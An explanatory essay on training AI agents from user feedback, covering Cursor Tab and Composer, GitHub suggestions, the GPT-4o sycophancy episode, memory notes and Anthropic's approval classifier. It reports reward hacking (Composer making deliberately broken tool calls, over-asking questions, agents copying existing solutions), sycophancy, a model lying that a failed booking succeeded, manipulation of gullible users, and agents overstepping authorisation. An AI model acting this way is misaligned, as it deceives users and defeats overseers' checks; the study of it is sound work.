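Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab only completes code, so it isn't an agent, but its decisions are simple enough to work through in full. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

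Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes the code so far gives no clue about what comes next, so a coding assistant must sometimes show nothing. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, which found that it used a separate filter for this. The filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions.

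In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that the programmer will accept. The average reward for showing the suggestion is then

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only if $p$ is above 0.25. If $p$ is 0.4, 100 suggestions bring 40 acceptances and 60 rejections, for a total of $30 - 15 = 15$ points. If $p$ is 0.1, they bring $7.5 - 22.5 = -15$ points, so the model does better by showing nothing.

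The same calculation works for any threshold $t$, with rewards of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, the threshold would be 50%. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model would always suggest something, because a rejection would carry no penalty. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model jumps to another place in the code.

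An invoice agent could use such a reward to decide whether to propose a payment or leave the invoice to the clerk. But $p$ would be the chance that the clerk approves the payment, not the chance that the payment is right. If the clerk approves 97 proposals in 100 whatever they contain, the agent will propose the payment at almost any threshold.

### How verdicts change the model

Nobody tells the Tab model what $p$ is. It learns through a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the size of each change to the model depends on the size of the reward:

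$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model, $J$ for the average reward, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$. $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in which to change $\theta$ for the fastest increase. For each logged suggestion, the training program finds the change to $\theta$ that would make the suggestion more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

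Suppose the model shows a particular suggestion with probability $q$, and a single number $\theta$ controls this probability through $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The formula then becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(p - 0.25)$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$, the result is 0.0375, so training makes the suggestion more frequent. With $p = 0.1$ it is −0.0375, and the suggestion becomes rarer. If $q$ has already fallen to 0.01, the result for $p = 0.4$ is only 0.0015, because the model rarely shows the suggestion and so receives hardly any verdicts on it. A good suggestion that the model has wrongly dropped will be slow to return.

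The policy gradient formula averages over actions by the current model, so it needs on-policy data. After an update, the logged actions are those of the previous version, and reweighting them, as in the shelving invoice example, only partly corrects for this. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours each time to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

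The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The benefit was fewer interruptions, and the figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

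### A similar result without approval as the reward

GitHub's "next edit suggestions" also predict a programmer's next change. The model GitHub first trained, on pull requests from inside the company, did worse than an ordinary language model. It rarely edited unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests contain only finished changes, without the order in which programmers made them, the attempts they abandoned or the moments when the right choice was to leave the code alone.

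GitHub then recorded editing sessions by staff volunteers and fine-tuned a model on them. After several releases it added reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a large language model that graded each suggestion against written criteria, including how easy the change was to read on screen. GitHub regularly checked the model's output for new kinds of unhelpful suggestions and updated the criteria.

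Users' reactions came in only at the end, when GitHub ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one and compare the results. Each row of the table compares a 2025 release with the version then in use. The last column combines the changes in the number of suggestions shown and the acceptance rate:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which users hid suggestions | Total accepted (calculated) |
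|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

Like the new Tab model, the May and November releases made fewer suggestions, with a higher acceptance rate and about the same number accepted. The products and their starting points differ, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. But a developer can evidently get this pattern without using acceptance as the reward.

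GitHub's approach also keeps the acceptance rate as a fairly independent test, because GitHub did not train the model to raise it. The independence is only partial, since GitHub uses the rate to choose which models to release. Over the summer it tried nearly 30 candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May model. A grader can also have blind spots, so the criteria needed constant revision.

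Some programmers also found the suggestions too frequent, while others wanted them all the time. A single threshold such as 25% therefore can't suit everyone, and GitHub was exploring a model that adapts to how each person accepts, dismisses or ignores suggestions.

### From single suggestions to an agent

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It learned most of its skills before any customer used it. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers first continued pretraining an existing model to improve its knowledge and coding ability, then used large-scale reinforcement learning. Much of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say they add real users' reactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the agent.

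One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Customers work with the current version, and software turns their reactions into rewards. A batch contains billions of tokens.
2. The training program calculates how to change the model and produces a new version.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own collection of coding tasks, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
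4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version and the next cycle begins.

Cursor needs large batches because the rewards are noisy even when the data are on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps. They don't list every signal behind the reward, but part of it comes from the agent's edits. In their tests, they track whether edits stay in the code and whether users send a dissatisfied message afterwards.

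In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and responses came 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes, a persistence rate of 60 edits in 100 would have risen to about 61. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates or a margin of error. Faster responses alone may also have put some users in a better mood.

Because the measures are close to what the training rewarded, they suggest the method worked as intended but are weak evidence that the code improved. In the SWE-chat sessions, developers kept more of the code that agents wrote almost alone, even though it introduced more security flaws.

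The tests before each release are also less independent than they look. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an old copy of the company's code accidentally got into that later model's training data and gave it an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor's product data, including interactions between developers and agents. The announcement describes reinforcement learning only on specially constructed problems and doesn't mention users' approval as a reward.

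### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without serving the purpose it was meant to measure. For example, an agent whose reward depends on a measure of code complexity may split its code into absurdly small functions. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards instead of doing better work.

Agents use commands called tool calls to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Its model, Composer, learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task.

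In the policy gradient formula, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. The average reward for an honest attempt is then $2p - 1$. If $p$ is 0.2, that is −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Training can encourage broken calls without rewarding them directly, because it makes failed attempts less likely and shifts their probability to whatever else the agent might do in that situation. Tab learned to stay silent in the same way, which Cursor intended, but Cursor wanted Composer to work.

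Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, any attempt that might succeed is worth more than a broken call.

The second loophole was harder to close. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward eventually made another question a worse choice than an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the agent's behaviour, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

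One possible remedy is a small penalty for each question. With the same rewards as before, an agent without a penalty will ask whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the penalty is 0.4, asking is better only when $2p - 1$ is below −0.4, or when $p$ is below 0.3. The right penalty depends on how much the answer helps and how much the interruption annoys the overseer. A question about damaged cartons could prevent a wrong payment, but if the agent asked about every invoice, the clerk would end up doing its work.

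### One attempt and one verdict

During training in a simulated environment, an agent can attempt the same task many times. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) score several attempts at one task and reinforce those that do better than the group's average. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the quality of the work from the difficulty of the task. A clerk may approve 19 out of 20 simple invoices but only half of the complicated ones, so approval of a simple invoice is weaker evidence of the agent's skill.

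A deployed agent usually makes one attempt and receives one verdict from its overseer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of the method behind Tab, rules out GRPO for this reason. The reproduction instead uses a simpler but noisier method that reinforces each completion according to its own reward and limits how much one update can change the model.

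A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 points out of 10, overtaking an untrained 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5. However, RLinf didn't have enough real users, so a language model gave the scores. The small model may partly have learned the scoring model's preferences.

On long tasks, it is also hard to tell from a single verdict which step went wrong. Cursor notes in its description of Composer 2.5 that one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore adds a short hint at the faulty step, such as a reminder of the available tools, and applies self-distillation to that step alone.

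Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, concentrate on the missing comparison. If the agent's only attempt is poor, the overseer's verdict lowers its probability but provides no better attempt to learn from. Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, lets the agent produce more attempts without asking the user to judge them:

1. Software saves a copy of the files and other starting conditions before the agent begins.
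2. The agent does the task once, and the user gives a score and a comment.
3. When the computer has time to spare, the agent attempts the task seven more times in separate copies of the starting conditions. It doesn't see the user's feedback.
4. An unchanged copy of the original model reads the task, the first attempt and the feedback, and writes a list of scoring criteria.
5. The same unchanged model scores each new attempt three times by these criteria, and software keeps the middle score.
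6. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the seven.

If $\hat r_k$ is the score of attempt $k$, the weight of that attempt in training is

$$\hat A_k = \frac{\hat r_k - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{standard deviation}(\hat r)}$$

Tan and colleagues leave the user's score out of this average because the model tends to score more generously than the user. Mixing the two would make the first attempt look worse than it was.

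The extra attempts help only if the scores are accurate enough. Let $g$ be the expected difference in true quality between the best of the seven attempts and a single attempt. Assume that the model's scores are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, apart from an error that affects all seven equally. Tan and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring attempt is then better than a single attempt by at least $g - 2\epsilon$ on average. The factor of two appears because the best attempt's score may be $\epsilon$ too low while a worse attempt's score is $\epsilon$ too high. If $g$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the average improvement is at least 0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is zero, so no improvement is guaranteed.

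They tested the method on a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, with 1,800 tasks from AI research and 2,000 office tasks, such as making a formatted workbook from several spreadsheets. A language model with a hidden list of criteria played the user. The gain during use is the average improvement over the untrained model on the same tasks, and the new tasks are 200 of each kind that Tan and colleagues kept out of training:

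| Training | Research, gain during use | Research, new tasks | Office, gain during use | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| First attempts only | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Seven extra attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Training on single attempts helped a lot with new research tasks but not with use in the office. Adding extra attempts helped in both. This takes more computing power, but on the research tasks it still did better than training on single attempts with a comparable amount.

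In a shorter test, Tan and colleagues made the user's feedback misleading with a probability of up to 0.8. The method still did better than a version that wrote its criteria without any feedback. They explain that the criteria remain tied to the task and the first attempt. The result suggests that some of the benefit comes from looking at the first attempt rather than from the user's verdict on it.

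An invoice agent could draft the same payment seven times in a copy of the accounts without paying anyone. The copy wouldn't contain what a colleague told the clerk about the crushed cartons, so all seven drafts would probably propose 1,200 euros. If the scoring criteria included her comment, all seven would lose the same number of points, so the comparison between them would remain fair. But a task that requires negotiating with a supplier is hard to repeat this way, because nobody can copy the supplier.

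### More approval, worse answers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

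The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings alone caused.

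Invented numbers show how a useful signal can do harm when its weight grows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of main reward and ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither answer has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

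OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

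Researchers had already seen similar effects in experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on the two simplest tests in a larger set, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

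Real people then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training made them approve more of the work, but the work was hardly more often correct:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong work that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
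| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the second row, the catch rate (the share of errors that people noticed) fell from 59% to 35%. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments whose flaws were hard to spot. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests. Both models were small by today's standards, and an overseer with more time might have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators extra for correct judgements, and many overseers spend less than three minutes on an approval.

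In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) alternated several times between collecting simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and training the model on them. In one test, a user asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often lied that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

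In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of the users were written to be gullible and to reward encouragement. The trained model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings but led the trained model to steer users away from booking. They also mixed in examples of safe behaviour. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour decreased only a little, although the model scored better on standard safety tests. Those tests often failed to detect the problem.

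Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore don't show how often real training produces manipulation. Still, the booking test is close to ordinary office work. An invoice agent could report a payment as made when the bank had refused it, and a clerk who saw only the report would approve the work.

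More recent work is less gloomy about feedback from users who do real work with the agent. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that continually optimising an imperfect reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that developers must keep improving the reward as the agent improves. But the team also considers users the most faithful judges, and relatively hard to fool, because they judge by whether the result is useful to them. Training on their feedback improved the team's coding agent on five internal tests, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. These tests measured task performance, though, so the gains don't rule out misleading behaviour elsewhere.

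### Can real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to hide. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test reveals that the score is undeserved. Real users will notice when their work isn't getting done. Developers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

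There is good evidence that automatic tests alone can miss cheating. The Qwen team examined its coding agent's attempts at programming tasks where only the final tests counted. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent looked for an existing solution, for example in the original pull request. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But the team didn't need users to discover this. After the team began checking the quality of the tasks and monitoring the agent's steps, the share of tasks solved by cheating on three public benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

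Cursor's argument also holds only if "our reward truly captures what users want", a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. The reward didn't do so in the case of the clarifying questions. Questions carried no penalty, so the problem didn't show up in the reward, and Cursor found it by watching how often the agent edited code. Users can correct a faulty reward only if their dissatisfaction affects it, or if somebody looks at what the agent is doing.

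The argument works best when users soon notice a failure and dislike it. A programmer who asks for a working button will complain if the button does nothing. The argument fails when users can't see the fault, as with the failed booking, or when they like it, as with flattery. It can also fail when the harm falls on a few people. An A/B test averages over all users, so strong complaints from 2% of them might not measurably change the result. The people harmed also may not complain, as the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment gave good ratings.

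The argument is weaker still because many users never report the failures they do notice. A customer of Zhang and colleagues' shopping agent might find out the next day that its promise of same-day delivery was false, but the error could affect the reward only if the customer complained.

Longer tasks may improve users' feedback. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, most users reacted within an hour of an edit. The researchers expect future agents to work in the background for hours, so feedback will become rarer but clearer because users will judge a complete result. Users will still give this feedback before many faults appear.

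The clerk's supplier credited the 60 euros for the crushed cartons after 12 days. An agent that changed every five hours would go through more than 50 versions in that time, so developers who wait for the outcome must train on the decisions of a version they replaced long ago. They could instead use the clerk's approvals at once, which reflect what she believed when she clicked, and correct the rewards when the outcomes arrive. But by then the agent may have spent 12 days learning from a mistake that she approved.

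## What can corrections improve besides the main model?

In the deployments described so far, updating the main model took between five hours and three months. Developers can also use a correction outside the main model, by storing it as a note that the agent reads before later tasks, training a small model that does one part of the work, writing a rule about which actions need approval, or adding a case to a test set.

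| Destination | When it takes effect | Cost | How to undo it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or instructions | Next task | Little to store, but longer prompts at every use | Delete the note and anything derived from it | One user, or everyone who shares the notes |
| Small component model | Next release of that component | Labelled examples, a short training run and tests | Restore the old component | Everyone who uses the system |
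| Approval rule or classifier | At once for a rule, after testing for a new classifier | Little for a rule; a classifier adds computing to each check | Delete the rule or restore the old classifier | One user, or everyone if the provider changes the defaults |
| Test set | Next comparison of versions | Labelling the case and running the tests | Remove the case | Everyone, through the choice of version |

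### From edits to written preferences

The idea of turning edits into stored preferences goes back to Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an encyclopedia article:

1. Software turns the article into a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the five earlier documents with the most similar numbers.
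2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those documents into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points".
3. The agent writes a summary with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the summary, and software measures the size of the edit.
5. If the edit is large, the language model writes a preference that would explain it. If the edit is small, software keeps the description from step 2, which seems to have worked.
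6. Software stores the preference alongside the numbers for this article.

GPT-4 played a user who wanted a different style for each kind of document. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent that knew the user's true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Matching preferences to documents was important. When a version of CIPHER inferred one preference from all past edits, its summaries needed 20% more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing.

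Gao and colleagues chose notes over fine-tuning because a separate model for each user would be expensive, and because further training could undo the safety behavior that developers had tested before release. Users can also read and correct a written preference.

### Reading a note and following it

An agent can have the right note in its prompt and still ignore it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected 142 cases from one person's coding sessions in which the agent had done something the user corrected. They built 19 new tasks from these cases, with 29 checks, such as whether the agent followed the user's rules on cleaning up. The results are averages over six models:

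| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus an automatic check of the agent's work | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. In these cases, checking the work helped a lot, but choosing the relevant rules made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then built a system that writes such rules and checks automatically, and tested it with simulated users. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the system broke the user's preferences in 34.7% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative. The agents' task scores hardly changed.

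Instruction files show the same pattern. Many software projects contain a file, often named AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to work there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on 138 tasks with and without developer-written files. The agents followed the instructions, but their success rate rose by only 2.4%, which could be chance. Such files also raised costs by over 20% on average. Such notes seem better for teaching an agent a project's conventions than for making it more capable.

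Notes can raise success rates when they contain knowledge the agent lacks. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran agents four times through 97 banking tasks and let them write a note after each attempt. With the model Mistral Large, success was 1.6 times the baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct steps after a failure. Because the tasks were the same each time, some of this gain comes from looking up a known solution. Tablan and colleagues work for a company that makes memory software. They also found that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 could each benefit from notes the other had written, so a company that changes models may be able to keep what its overseers taught the old one.

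The wording of a note matters too. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) turned raw corrections into short commands and showed the agent each one at the step where it applied. On their own set of 71 scenarios, agents complied 95% of the time, compared with 55% when software retrieved pieces of old sessions.

### Whose note applies?

Two clerks may give the same agent opposite rules. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system follows the rule of whoever is asking, if that person has one. Otherwise it uses the rule that more corrections support, and if there is no majority, it applies neither. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but if one clerk is right about the tax code and the other is wrong, the agent will keep applying the wrong rule for the clerk who gave it.

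According to GitHub, its coding assistant, Copilot, shares notes on facts about a project across its features but makes notes on a person's preferences available only to that person. GitHub (2026) tested the shared notes with real developers, who merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had notes and 83% when it didn't. The agents write many of these notes from the code, so we can't tell from the test how much people's corrections contributed.

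Each shared note cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent has to check those lines before relying on the note. Notes expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026), and a project's owners can review and delete them, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). A clerk's note about a discount agreed by phone is harder to verify because the agent has no file to check it against.

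### Outdated notes

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to deduct a 5% discount from a supplier's invoices, and the discount ends in June. In July she rejects a payment that still includes the deduction. If nobody changes the note that stores her original instruction, the agent will propose the same deduction in August.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 100 of the SWE-chat sessions and found 40 apparent cases of this problem, in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied. They then gave a coding agent faulty notes in 150 test cases. The agent acted correctly in 38.7% of them, and in 93.3% when a separate system checked and repaired the notes first. That system looks up facts that a computer can verify and asks the developer about the rest.

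An outdated note is harder to notice when nobody contradicts it directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. For the simpler kind of change, it recognised the old information as outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% when the user's question took the old information for granted. Newer models may do better. Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system that often found the old note that new evidence contradicted, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

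Correcting a note in an agent's memory may also not undo its effects, because the agent may have drawn conclusions from the note and stored them separately. In the tests in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly if such a conclusion remained after the original fact was corrected, and 99.6% if it was removed too. Telling the agent about the mistake may not be enough either. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines claims that agents had accepted from users and saved. When the user took a claim back in conversation, one agent's failure rate on related questions fell from 36.3% to 33.6%. Explicitly correcting the stored notes lowered it to 30.3%.

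Some notes are wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two agents' memories, where the agents had stored 86–100% of the proposals that the user never acknowledged as confirmed facts. This is the same error as counting silence as approval, but it affects the next task.

An agent that asks questions before it acts may still not notice that a user's preferences have changed. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), such agents rarely asked questions after a change because they already seemed to have the answer in their notes. They needed corrections after they acted to replace the old preference.

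### A smaller router at Nvidia

Many agents consist of several models, and developers can retrain one without changing the others. The best-documented example is Nvidia's assistant for its more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. A model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialist components, such as the ones for company policies or holiday calendars. Another model rewords the question to make searching easier.

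Shukla and colleagues examined the 495 negative ratings from the first three months and attributed 26 (5.25%) to the router. For instance, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays, which couldn't answer it. They also manually reviewed 250 ratings and estimated that another 3.2% came from bad rewording. In one case, the model expanded "RESS", the real estate and site services department, to "Resource Planning". The remaining 91.5% had other causes, such as failed searches or poorly written answers.

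Few of the reports were usable as training examples:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions in three months, at 2,000 a week | about 26,000 |
| Ratings | 1,224 |
| Negative ratings | 495 |
| Routing corrections used | 32 |
| Rewording corrections used | 4 |

That is about one usable correction for every 700 questions. (The error analysis lists 26 routing errors, not 32, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Company privacy rules restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which made the work harder.

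For the router, Shukla and colleagues combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples, the same number as the positive ratings they had collected. They removed duplicates, trained on 60% of the remaining 685 and tested on the rest. The old router, Llama 3.1 70B, has 70 billion parameters. The new one has 8 billion:

| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 s |
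| 8 billion, untrained | 14% | 0.08 s |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |

The new router was much faster and cheaper but no more accurate. Each router scored 96% on about 274 test questions, or roughly 11 errors, so the test could not detect a small difference in accuracy.

Four corrections were too few to train the rewording model, so Shukla and colleagues gave them as examples to a much larger model, which generated 5,000 artificial ones. After training on most of these, a small model reworded 77.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the large model it replaced. It also took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. But the test questions were artificial too, so the gain on employees' real questions may differ.

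Even perfect versions of both components would have dealt with less than a tenth of the complaints. The project shows that a company can use feedback to make part of an assistant smaller without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that feedback made the answers better.

### Rules about what needs approval

Some corrections are most useful for deciding when the agent should ask a person. If a clerk has twice stopped an agent from paying an outdated bank account, her employer can add a rule that the agent must ask whenever the account on an invoice differs from the one on file. This doesn't make the agent better at choosing the account, but it lets the clerk check the invoices where the choice matters.

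Coding agents offer similar controls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks riskier actions in place of the user. Users can tell it in plain language which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. These instructions take effect without training and apply only where the user or company has set them. Anthropic's list of more than twenty blocking rules applies to everyone by default.

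A permission rule can easily allow more than the user meant to approve. For example, a user who is tired of approving one harmless command may permit a whole class of commands. Auto mode therefore suspends very broad permissions and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies up code.

### Fifty-two refusals as a test

To measure how often its classifier misses dangerous actions, Anthropic gathered 52 cases from employees' sessions in which an agent overstepped what the user had authorised. In each case, either the employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous during real work, and somebody has to record and label it.

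The classifier missed 17% of these actions, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If both sets were random samples, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions would probably be between 0.3% and 0.5%, but the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

A set this small can show that the classifier is far from perfect, but it is unreliable for detecting modest improvements. Suppose a new version catches three of the nine missed actions and misses no others. The miss rate falls by a third, but two equally good versions would differ this clearly by chance about one time in four. Reading the individual failures may be more informative. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

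The 52 cases are also not a random sample, because they include only actions that an employee or a reviewer noticed. Actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic used the same cases to adjust the classifier and choose between designs, so the 17% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

Artificial cases are easier to collect than real ones. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. This figure is more precise, but it covers only one kind of danger and can't replace the figure from real sessions.

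Anthropic plans to add to the set of real cases. Keeping them out of training is a sacrifice when there are so few, but it is probably worthwhile, because a few dozen examples will change a large model very little but can be enough to reveal a serious weakness.

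## How far can approvals be trusted?

A bad action that nobody notices can't become one of Anthropic's 52 test cases, and may even be logged as approved. The value of an approval therefore depends on how often the overseer catches bad actions.

### Over-reliance and oversight fatigue

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's work more readily than its reliability justifies. Oversight fatigue is the decline in attention over many repeated checks. A break would help with fatigue but not with over-reliance, because a clerk who trusts an invoice agent too much may approve even the first payment of the day without checking it properly, while a clerk who tires checks the first ten properly and skims the hundredth.

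Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied over-reliance on automation in aviation and healthcare and called it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, describes two forms. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a clerk pays into an outdated account because the agent gave no warning. In a commission error, they follow a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk pays into that account because the agent told her to.

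Overseers can also become complacent, meaning they check a machine too rarely. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), this happens when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most overseers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with very reliable systems. In one experiment it cites, people noticed more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. As an agent improves, its overseer may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors.

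Research on fatigue goes back to the psychologist Mackworth, who showed in 1948 that people watching for occasional signals miss more of them as time passes. In his experiments, the decline was clear after half an hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work since then.

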